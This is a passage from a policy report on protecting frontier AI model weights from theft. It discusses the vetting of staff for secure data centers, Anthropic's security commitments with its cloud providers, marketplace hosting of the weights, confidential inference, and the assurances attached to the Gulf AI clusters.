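The ban became law in December 2025. Dudley and Burke (2025) report in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* that the law bars anyone based in China or another adversarial country from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems. Microsoft has since cut cloud staff in China for reasons beyond the ban. Feng (2026) links the cuts to restrictions on data moving between China and the United States in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*.

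The law covers the Pentagon's systems but not a private lab's cluster, so a lab that wants the same protection has to put it in its contract. Microsoft has not said where the engineers who support Fairwater are based. It is unclear whether other operators have used escorts. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record to ProPublica, and Oracle did not respond. Restricting where engineers are based also does not protect against an engineer in the United States whom a foreign service has recruited.

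An air gap could make arrangements like digital escorts more common. If a network switch on an isolated cluster fails in an unfamiliar way, the engineers who wrote its software can't log in to fix it and have to tell someone inside what to type. The SL5 draft's escort rule requires a log of everything outsiders do in the secure area, but it does not mention the escort's technical skill, which the Pentagon's September rule handles better.

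### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

The Pentagon could at least demand changes from its supplier. It may not even be clear whether a lab's security promises cover its supplier's staff. In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this problem in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which concerned the ASL-3 Security Standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

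Habryka argued that weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and its availability in many of their regions suggests that copies of the weights are in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably not protected against those teams and was therefore breaking its policy.

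Habryka gave several numbers in the discussion that followed. All of them are personal guesses, and none comes with a calculation.

| What Habryka was estimating | Guess |
|---|---|
| Chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft has a team capable of such a theft | 50% |
| Chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year | About 6% |
| People with high-level access to systems holding the weights, if cloud staff count | 2,000 to 3,000 |
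| People Habryka had expected that group to contain | 50 to 100 |
| Chance that an agreed neutral judge would share Habryka's reading of the policy | 75% |

Habryka did not consider the situation especially reckless, and thought Anthropic's security promises had been unrealistically ambitious from the start.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that a policy change in May 2025 had addressed the concerns by excluding "sophisticated insiders" from the standard.

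Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said the scenario was out of scope. He understood an insider to be anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer, and cited a similar definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve a theft. He also thought most people in the excluded group worked at Anthropic, not at its partners.

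The two replies are consistent only if the standard applies in the cloud but excludes the people there with the most access. Whether this is the right reading of the policy depends on a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, and the footnote to those words divides insiders by their access. A basic insider has no access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to such systems or can request it for a limited time.

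The footnote is attached to a phrase about employees, which supports Habryka's reading. So does the change log, which justifies the exclusion on the grounds that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of theft. The definition itself fits Karnofsky's reading better, because a cloud technician who opens servers does have access to systems that process the weights. On that reading, though, the definition may cover thousands of people. Karnofsky later said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems instead.

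Whether cloud staff count as insiders makes little difference to protection against states. The standard already excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, and version 2.2 widened the exclusion from "highly sophisticated" state-compromised insiders to all state-compromised insiders. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an Amazon technician to steal Claude, the standard did not cover the theft either way.

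Anthropic explained the exclusion by saying that its main concern at that level of capability was that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. That argument is reasonable for amateurs making weapons, but much weaker for a state that wants the model for its own research or hacking.

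Habryka's point about physical access also applies more to states than to corporate spies. A cloud company that stole from a tenant would risk criminal charges and the loss of its other customers' trust. A foreign government has much less to lose, and it only needs to recruit someone who already works in the building rather than an executive.

### From commitments to recommendations

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to apply at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop state-level theft, to any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced this promise with a recommendation to the whole industry.

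Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

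This argument works better for pausing development than for guarding weights. A lab benefits from protecting its own secrets even if its rivals are careless. But a state may steal a similar model from a careless rival instead, leaving the careful lab with slower research and the world no safer. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far ahead the careful lab is. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this, since it commits the company to delaying development as needed if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead.

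Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of misconduct by people or models. These searches could catch a dishonest researcher, but an operator's technician who attaches a device to a server may leave no trace in the lab's logs.

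Version 3.4 recommends preventing even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, from gaining much ability to cause a catastrophe. It mentions employees and contractors but has no clause on cloud providers' staff. It also says that companies under a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the corporate theft Habryka described would no longer count as a threat, but a technician working for a foreign state still would, unless that state had joined too.

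### The draft standard's five tiers

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every job to one of five tiers according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The tiers would also apply to outside developers who work on critical components.

| Tier | Vetting | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form and basic checks; rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
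| 2 | Same form, more checks | Same as tier 1 |
| 3 | Same form, more checks | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds interviews with the person and their references | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval |
| 5 (custody of weights) | Same interviews; rescreening every 13 months | Also accepts special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

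Even someone in tier 4 needs an escort in the secure area. The two-person rule also applies to work at a keyboard, where two people must authorize any sensitive operation on the weights and at least one must be in tier 5. The system can enforce this by splitting a secret key so that neither half works alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider the two-person rule particularly important because private vetting is a limited defense against sophisticated adversaries.

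On a dedicated cluster, the operator would have to run this program for its own staff. At Abilene, Oracle would also have to persuade Crusoe to run one.

### What a private employer cannot learn

The disclosure form is modeled on SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. A government investigator can compare an applicant's foreign contacts with secret intelligence about those people, but the draft's vetting relies on sources that private companies may lawfully use, such as court records, former employers and references. A competent intelligence service would choose or prepare a recruit whose public record is clean.

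Lying on a company's form also carries a lighter penalty, usually just the loss of the job, whereas a false answer on the SF-86 can be a federal crime.

Laws that protect workers also limit vetting. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraph tests, which some intelligence agencies require. Polygraphs are unreliable, so the ban may matter little. Disability law prohibits medical questions before a job offer, which limits when employers could ask some of the mental health questions on SF-86, the federal security clearance form.

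Citizenship is a bigger obstacle. Federal law generally prohibits employers from rejecting legally protected workers because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. A lab therefore can't simply copy the Pentagon's rule. Questions about relatives abroad could also lead to claims of national origin discrimination. Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

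They also question whether the monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which many secure doors use. California gives employees rights over their personal data and regulates background reports based on interviews.

A government security clearance would solve several of these problems, but RAND lists a government sponsor and official duties that require classified information as necessary for one, and a technician who replaces servers on a commercial campus normally has neither. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legislation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program that would include personnel security.

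### An insider convicted of stealing AI secrets

The clearest prosecution of an insider in AI so far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to prosecutors, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. The copying began in 2022, but Google did not discover it until late 2023.

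Ding had secretly taken on roles at technology companies in China. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work while Ding was in China. The draft's rules on second jobs, foreign contacts and travel are aimed at this behavior. But they depend on the employee's honesty, so they would have helped mainly if Google had checked the answers against other evidence. The badge trick would also have been harder at a door that admits one person at a time and checks more than a card.

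The case involved neither a cloud operator's technician nor the theft of model weights, but that is weak reassurance because prosecutions include only people who were caught. Ding was also convicted more than three years after the copying began, by which time a stolen frontier model would have lost most of its value.

### A campus with 1,000 staff

Suppose a campus has 1,000 permanent staff, of whom 300 regularly work in the secure halls. Each day 400 contractors also arrive, and 100 of them need to enter those halls. If two escorts watch each group of four contractors, the operator needs 50 escorts on every day shift, or about 60 employees after allowing for holidays and training. If the escorts come from the rest of the permanent staff, about 360 people would need the highest tier of vetting.

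The yearly vetting is manageable. The operator would rescreen about 330 people in the top tier and at least 430 in the others, or roughly three every working day. If a top-tier screening takes an investigator 40 hours and each of the others takes five, nine full-time investigators could do the work. The first round would take them about 13 months, a long delay for a campus otherwise ready to open.

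Escorting is much more expensive. The operator could instead give the 100 contractors top-tier vetting and let them in without escorts. Even if each job changed hands twice a year, the extra screening would take only four or five investigators, instead of 60 escorts. But at that turnover, 200 more people a year would get unescorted access, many of them would leave within months, and each new contractor could not fix anything until approved.

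Vetting would also miss some spies and flag some honest people. If two of the 360 worked for a foreign state, and vetting caught half of all spies but wrongly flagged 2 percent of everyone else, it would flag one spy and about seven honest employees, and miss the other spy. The operator would then have to work out which of the eight was the spy without access to government intelligence.

The two-person rule is meant to stop a spy who gets through screening. It works if the partner is honest and understands what the other person is doing, and Microsoft's escorts fell short on the second condition. If two spies passed the screening, random daily pairing would put them together on one day in 359, or about once every 17 months at 250 shifts a year. SL4's suggested cap would let them send only about 90 megabytes of a two-terabyte model over the network in an eight-hour shift. They could still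 carry the weights out on a drive the size of a stick of gum, so guards would have to search people in the top tier as thoroughly as everyone else.

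## Frontier models sold through several cloud marketplaces

Careful vetting at one campus protects only the copies of the weights on that campus. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their models through cloud marketplaces, catalogs where a cloud company's customers choose a model and pay for it on their usual bill. Some marketplaces pass each request back to the lab, while others run the model on the cloud company's own machines, so those machines must hold a full copy of the weights.

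### Where each model runs

As of late 2026, customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google Cloud describes Claude Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to a limited group of customers.

Amazon sells Claude through two services. One is Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from many developers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, AWS manages the machines and Anthropic's staff have no access to them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the other, which Anthropic operates itself on AWS infrastructure. Google also offers Claude through two services. Google runs one itself, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models available there. Anthropic manages the other on Google's cloud,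 according to its *Claude on Google Cloud*.

In Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, Azure machines run only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Requests for Fable and Mythos go to Anthropic's own infrastructure, so Microsoft can sell these models without holding their weights. That infrastructure may include buildings Anthropic doesn't own, since the company also runs Claude for customers on Amazon's Rainier cluster.

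OpenAI's models were tied to Microsoft for longer, but InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement to allow sales through other providers. GPT-6 Astra became available on Bedrock on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS's *OpenAI on Amazon Bedrock* states that AWS infrastructure hosts the models, so Amazon's machines hold copies of the model that OpenAI trained at Abilene. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models.

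| Product | Who runs the model | Where the weights are | Strongest models offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS machines | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS machines; possibly elsewhere for workspaces created before 18 September 2026 | Fable 5.2 |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google machines | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
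| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google machines | All Claude models, according to Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft machines | Opus 5.5 |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS machines | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

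Each of these hosts may keep the weights in several places. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions, from Oregon to Cape Town, where customers can use Claude through one of Bedrock's two interfaces. AWS may not keep weights in all 27, because it can forward requests to other regions. But seven, including Tokyo, Stockholm and Ohio, can handle requests locally, so each must have the weights of at least one Claude model. AWS also added Fable 5.1 to GovCloud in September (AWS, 2026).

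### How Bedrock holds the weights

AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate "deployment account", according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. An account here is an isolated set of machines, files and permissions. A customer's prompt travels over AWS's network to the model in that account, and the developer cannot access the account. An older answer on an AWS forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes a description of "escrow" accounts to which developers uploaded their models. Bedrock could call the models there, but those accounts had no permission to access Bedrock's own accounts.

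This design keeps customers' prompts away from the lab, so a bank can use Claude without showing Anthropic its documents. But Anthropic can no longer inspect the copy of the weights it gives AWS and has to rely on AWS to notice a theft.

Anthropic and AWS both use the phrase "zero operator access", but in different and limited senses. Anthropic means that its own staff can't reach the machines. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* applies the phrase to the security of customers' data, with exceptions for particular models. Some developers let AWS offer their models only if AWS employees review prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Amazon comes closest to a promise about weights when it advertises "zero operator access at the chip" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, since a chip's memory holds the weights as well as the prompts. But the announcement doesn't explain how the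 hardware enforces this.

The public descriptions also do not specify who holds the encryption keys. Poolside, another developer on Bedrock, says its models are encrypted in storage inside a deployment account. But AWS runs the models without the developer's involvement, so its systems must be able to decrypt the weights, whoever officially owns the key. Encrypted storage protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but the lab depends on Amazon's Nitro hardware and internal rules to protect them from a dishonest AWS employee.

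Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, including access approval, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. The list doesn't mention a limit on outgoing bandwidth, which Anthropic highlights for its own systems, although Anthropic may require one privately. The document also lists attacks on cloud providers as a way to steal weights. But the ASL-3 standard doesn't cover states that target Anthropic, so a partner could meet all these conditions and still be far from SL4.

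Customers have good reasons to want the weights in their own cloud. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organizations that need FedRAMP High or Impact Level 4 or 5, or that want AWS to be the only company processing their data. If a customer won't send its data to the lab, the lab has to put its weights in the customer's cloud, so the number of copies will grow as more customers insist on this.

### What each extra copy adds

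RAND lists less secure copies of model weights among its attack routes because an attacker who steals one doesn't need to breach the well-guarded store. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of that list by the law firm Hogan Lovells, classes these copies as a way to bypass the main security system.

Suppose that *n* hosts each have a copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent probability *p* of being stolen in a given year. The probability that at least one copy is stolen that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

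For example, if five hosts each have a 2 percent chance of a theft per year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. The 2 percent is made up, as no public data would support a real estimate.

Moving one of the five copies to a site that no thief could enter would reduce the total risk only from 9.6 to 7.8 percent. Removing the copy from one marketplace would reduce it by the same amount and cost far less than building such a site, though the lab would lose some sales. Removing the copies from two marketplaces would reduce the risk to 5.9 percent.

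What counts as one host may depend on the attacker. A technician who steals from servers would have to be in a particular building, so Bedrock's seven regions are seven separate places to guard. If an attacker has taken over AWS's control plane, though, all seven may count as one host.

Hosts are also rarely independent, because they may run the same software on the same chips. The table holds each of the five hosts' risk at about 2 percent a year and varies only how much of that risk comes from a flaw they all share.

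| Source of each host's risk | Chance that at least one host loses the weights |
|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 9.6% |
| Half separate, half shared | 5.9% |
| Entirely shared | 2% |

Sharing all software across the five hosts is safer than sharing none only if the yearly risk of theft through a shared flaw stays below 9.6 percent. At 2 percent, sharing looks safer because all the hosts would lose the weights in the same year, leaving most years without a theft. But the risk is unlikely to stay that low, because a flaw that opens five hosts is worth more to attackers than a flaw that opens one, and they will work harder to find it.

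A shared attacker also changes the result, because the formula works only if each host faces its own attacks. A state that can run only one top-priority operation would choose the most promising host, and the total risk would be close to the risk at that host. Extra copies would still help the attacker by giving it more targets to choose from. The formula fits ordinary state operations better, because the top countries can run enough of those in a year to try all five hosts. What they learned at the first host would probably help them at the second.

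### Confidential inference

Extra copies would be much less dangerous if the host couldn't read them. That is the aim of confidential inference, which uses confidential computing to run a finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by Anthropic and an AI security company, sets out a design in which the lab, the cloud company and the customer don't have to trust one another with their secrets. For the weights, it works like this:

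1. The lab encrypts the weights, which can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The cloud company starts a program in a protected area of a server and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The program sends an attestation report to a key service. The report includes a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this program can read.
4. The key service checks the report. If it matches an approved program, the service uses the public key to encrypt the weights' decryption key, then sends it to the program.
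5. The program decrypts the weights and answers prompts. It can communicate with the outside only through one fixed channel.

The program contains no secrets of its own, so the lab and the cloud company can both read its source code and check that it doesn't leak anything. It also doesn't need to change for every new model.

Much depends on the location of the key service, because whoever controls it can unlock the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options:

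| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud, in the lab's account | Convenient, and may support attestation already | The cloud company, or a thief with the lab's administrator account, could get the weights decrypted |
| A machine that the lab controls | The cloud company can't change the rules for releasing keys | The lab has to build a secure key service and connect to it over an outside network |
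| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves the protected area | Difficult to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option. Without permanent storage, the key service has to run continuously and keep its key in memory, which is awkward in a data center where hardware fails every day.

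One proposal for particularly risky models is to keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. That could work for a model with a few users, but a large commercial service replaces servers so often that its key service might seldom be offline.

A well-placed key service can still release the key to the wrong program. If the lab finds a flaw in one version of the program but forgets to remove that version from the approved list, an attacker could run the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. Someone who breaks into the computer that builds the program could also insert malicious code that isn't in the source code, so reviewers wouldn't see it. One defense is for both companies to build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

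The hardware has weaknesses too, including physical attacks such as TEE.fail that can fake an attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave the connections between accelerators out of their design, a serious gap because frontier models are usually too large for one accelerator. Anyone who steals the encrypted file can keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

The design protects a model only while it is answering prompts. An attacker could still steal the weights from an insecure backup or an unencrypted copy left over from training.

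Much of the technology is already on sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have confidential computing services that provide parts of the design, and AWS has published a sample project that runs a language model in one. Microsoft says Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems in Azure. Blackwell chips have a confidential mode. OpenAI and Anthropic also have joint projects in this area with Microsoft and Amazon. Some marketplaces may already run frontier models with confidential computing, but the companies have not shown that they do so for Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

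### Keeping the strongest models at home

A lab could avoid much of the problem by selling its older or weaker models widely and keeping its strongest in one well-guarded enclave. This fits RAND's suggestion that companies could match security measures to the risk each model poses. The theft of a model well behind the frontier would cost the lab some money but might give a state little it couldn't get elsewhere.

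Foundry shows that a lab can split its models this way and still sell all of them. Customers can require Azure-hosted models to process their requests within the United States, but Anthropic doesn't offer that option for models on its own infrastructure. Security may not be the reason for the split, since a shortage of suitable Azure machines would explain it equally well.

Anthropic doesn't apply the same split elsewhere. AWS and Google both run Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. New models also reach these clouds quickly. Google Cloud made Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026 (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). AWS launched it the same month and called it the first generally available "Mythos-class" model (AWS, 2026). Mythos Preview was still unreleased that spring, so a model of this class went from internal use to two other companies' catalogs within months.

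Restricting who may use a model makes misuse by customers less likely but doesn't reduce the number of places a thief could steal its weights from. Few customers can use Mythos 5.2, but it is on both clouds. In August, Amazon began offering eligible Bedrock customers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was trained specifically for cybersecurity.

An enclave makes much more sense for models that aren't on sale yet. The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and use them internally for months before release. During that time, a lab could keep the weights and training snapshots in an enclave without losing sales.

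Much of this protection would end on release day if the lab then sent the weights to several clouds. A state that stole them would be some months behind the lab, which might by then have a better model. That delay is valuable if the main worry is a race to build stronger AI, but less so if it is what a thief could do with the model, because a model that can find zero-days can still do harm after its successor is finished.

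### Why a public service can't be air-gapped

A lab couldn't air-gap a model that it sells online, even if it kept a single copy in a single building. Prompts have to come in and answers have to go out, so a one-way link wouldn't work either. A single Bedrock customer can request a limit of up to 500,000 output tokens per minute without extra approval from Anthropic, about ten times SL4's suggested cap for a two-terabyte model.

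Marketplaces need further connections. Bedrock has to check each customer's identity, record usage for billing and send logs to other AWS services. When Claude runs on Azure, Anthropic stores usage data and its safety filter scores on its own systems outside Azure, so data has to pass regularly between the two companies' systems.

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, and called its bandwidth limits a step in that direction. Air-gapping every copy of a model would mean withdrawing it from all the marketplaces and from Anthropic's own public service. An air gap is therefore realistic only for models that a lab is training or using internally. For models sold to customers, SL5 depends on RAND's other option, a security module that can answer prompts but cannot release the weights.

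## Clusters in the Gulf states and the assurances attached to them

A model that serves customers online needs a copy of its weights wherever it runs. Some of the largest planned sites are in the Gulf, where a foreign government may control the landlord. The main case is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi planned for OpenAI. It would be somewhat larger than the Abilene campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the cluster is the first phase of a five-gigawatt project whose unveiling the US and Emirati presidents attended in May 2025.

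### Stargate UAE in late 2026

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia will supply the processors and Cisco the networking and security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official announcement. The Japanese investment company SoftBank is also a partner. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost at $30 billion. It also reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42.

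The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. That would power about 97,000 chips at Abilene's number of chips per megawatt. On 17 November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described this capacity as "supposed to be live this year", so it had apparently not opened by then.

It is less certain that OpenAI will move in. In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease and that the deal appeared stalled. Two days later, the Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had paused its plans to lease the site after war damage to similar facilities. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". These accounts can all be true, because G42 can finish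 the buildings without a signed tenant.

Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has continued to work with the country, signing agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A lab that raises money from a government's funds may find it harder to refuse that government's requests about security.

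Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, a partnership that the Biden administration supported, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than six gigawatts of computing capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية, 2026) reported in September. Humain and Amazon, one of its partners, announced in May 2025 that they would invest more than $5 billion in AI infrastructure in the country.

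### Export rules and the agreement between governments

US export law is the most binding of the assurances because breaking it can be a crime. The current rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July. It lets three groups receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
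- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- eight US companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, but not Anthropic.

A shipment still needs a license unless the buyer, the final recipient and every end user are on the list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion. If that officer spent one minute on each of 97,000 chips, checking them all once would take about 40 working weeks, which explains the interest in automated tracking.

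G42's place on the list expires on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes a US company or the department extends its approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. If registering a parent company in Delaware were enough, the same people could still control the buildings.

Under earlier licenses, G42 had to meet US conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. License conditions don't apply to shipments that need no license, so the department's leverage over new chips comes mainly from its power to change the list. General restrictions on dangerous end uses still apply. The arrangement doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so companies still need a license to ship advanced chips there.

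The rule does not mention model weights. The broader Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. In July 2026, a senior official told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis. A lab's decision to put weights in Abu Dhabi therefore gets less scrutiny under export law than an unlisted company's purchase of the chips to run them.

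The agreement between the two governments is less specific. In May 2025, the Commerce Department promised that the campus would meet "robust US security standards" and that a joint working group would monitor progress, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech* (2025). Reuters reported that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

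After the working group met in March 2026, the State Department tied the UAE's continued access to US chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The obvious penalty for breaking this agreement is to stop selling chips, which would hurt G42 but would not recover a stolen model.

### What the companies promise

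When Microsoft invested in G42, the two companies signed an assurance agreement developed with their governments. They described it as a binding commitment to follow best practices for secure and responsible AI. That description is too general to match to any SL4 measure, so the agreement isn't evidence that Microsoft meets one in the UAE. A useful version would list which models Microsoft may run there and who holds the encryption keys.

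G42's own system, which is much more concrete, keeps US chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with access controls, staff screening, constant monitoring and separation from other systems. G42 says these controls align with the principles of NIST's general security catalogue, which the SL5 draft adapts. The UAE's ambassador promised regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments, in Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*.

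Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gives the best public description of the buildings. G42 physically separates the computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems, so that an attacker can't reach the servers through a flaw in a cheap camera. This addresses one of the risks IAPS raised about data centers in general. G42 screens workers, customers and visitors, and doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work at its data centers. It also monitors computing levels for signs that a customer is training a dangerously large model.

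These details come from G42 and from Semafor's earlier reporting, and describe G42's data centers in general rather than Stargate UAE. They are still more than Amazon has published about New Carlisle. G42 had an incentive to disclose them because it was trying to persuade the US government to let it buy chips. US operators already have their chips, so they lack that incentive.

In February 2026, G42 added a plan for a "Common Operating Picture", which would continuously verify where each US chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorized. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called it a pilot "on a voluntary basis". After the March meeting, the State Department said that G42 and its US partners were still exploring it.

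The last assurance is that US companies operate the clusters, and the US government has given this a lot of weight. In October 2025, the first chip exports under the new partnership reportedly went only to American companies such as Oracle. G42 announced its own approval the following month. If Oracle's staff administer the machines, G42 would play roughly the same role at Stargate UAE as Crusoe does at Abilene, but G42's owner also runs the UAE's national security policy.

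| Assurance | What it restricts | Who checks | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule | Sending AI chips to companies not on the list | US Commerce Department | Chips |
| Agreement between governments | AI ties with China; access to chips without security compliance | Joint working group | Mainly chips |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Insecure or irresponsible use of AI, in general terms | The companies, in consultation with both governments | Unclear |
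| Regulated Technology Environment | Access by unapproved people and customers | G42, outside auditors and both governments | Chips, and weights indirectly |
| Operation by US companies | G42's control over the machines, depending on the contracts | The operator and the lab | Both, but weakly against physical access |

### Counting chips doesn't protect weights

Most of these assurances address the fear that Nvidia chips will end up in China. An accurate inventory can reveal a stolen chip because its slot in the server is empty, but it would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, since the original file stays in place. Someone could copy two terabytes over an ordinary data center link in 27 minutes, and every chip would still be in its rack and pass its location check.

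Some of the controls, such as a locked hall and a screened workforce, would make it harder to reach both the chips and the weights. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also includes AI models among the things the framework secures. But G42's proposed tracking follows chips, workloads and tokens, and a thief could copy the weights as a file without the model producing any tokens. SL4's cap on outgoing data would be a more direct defense, but G42's published description doesn't include one.

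It is hard to tell which weights OpenAI would put at the site. Its policy for partner countries requires its approval for any access to its models but doesn't rule out any particular model. The cluster's stated purpose suggests that at least some recent models would have to be there. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. G42's chief executive also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Halls that provide these services can't meet the air-gap requirement or stay within SL4's suggested cap.

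Speed is a weak reason to keep the weights in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi is roughly 5,000 kilometers from central Europe. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel that far through cable and back, a delay that a person reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. Data laws are a better reason. According to Semafor, the UAE saw a 2018 US law as a threat to its sovereignty because the law lets American courts demand data that US companies hold abroad. A government with that worry will want the model to run where its data is stored.

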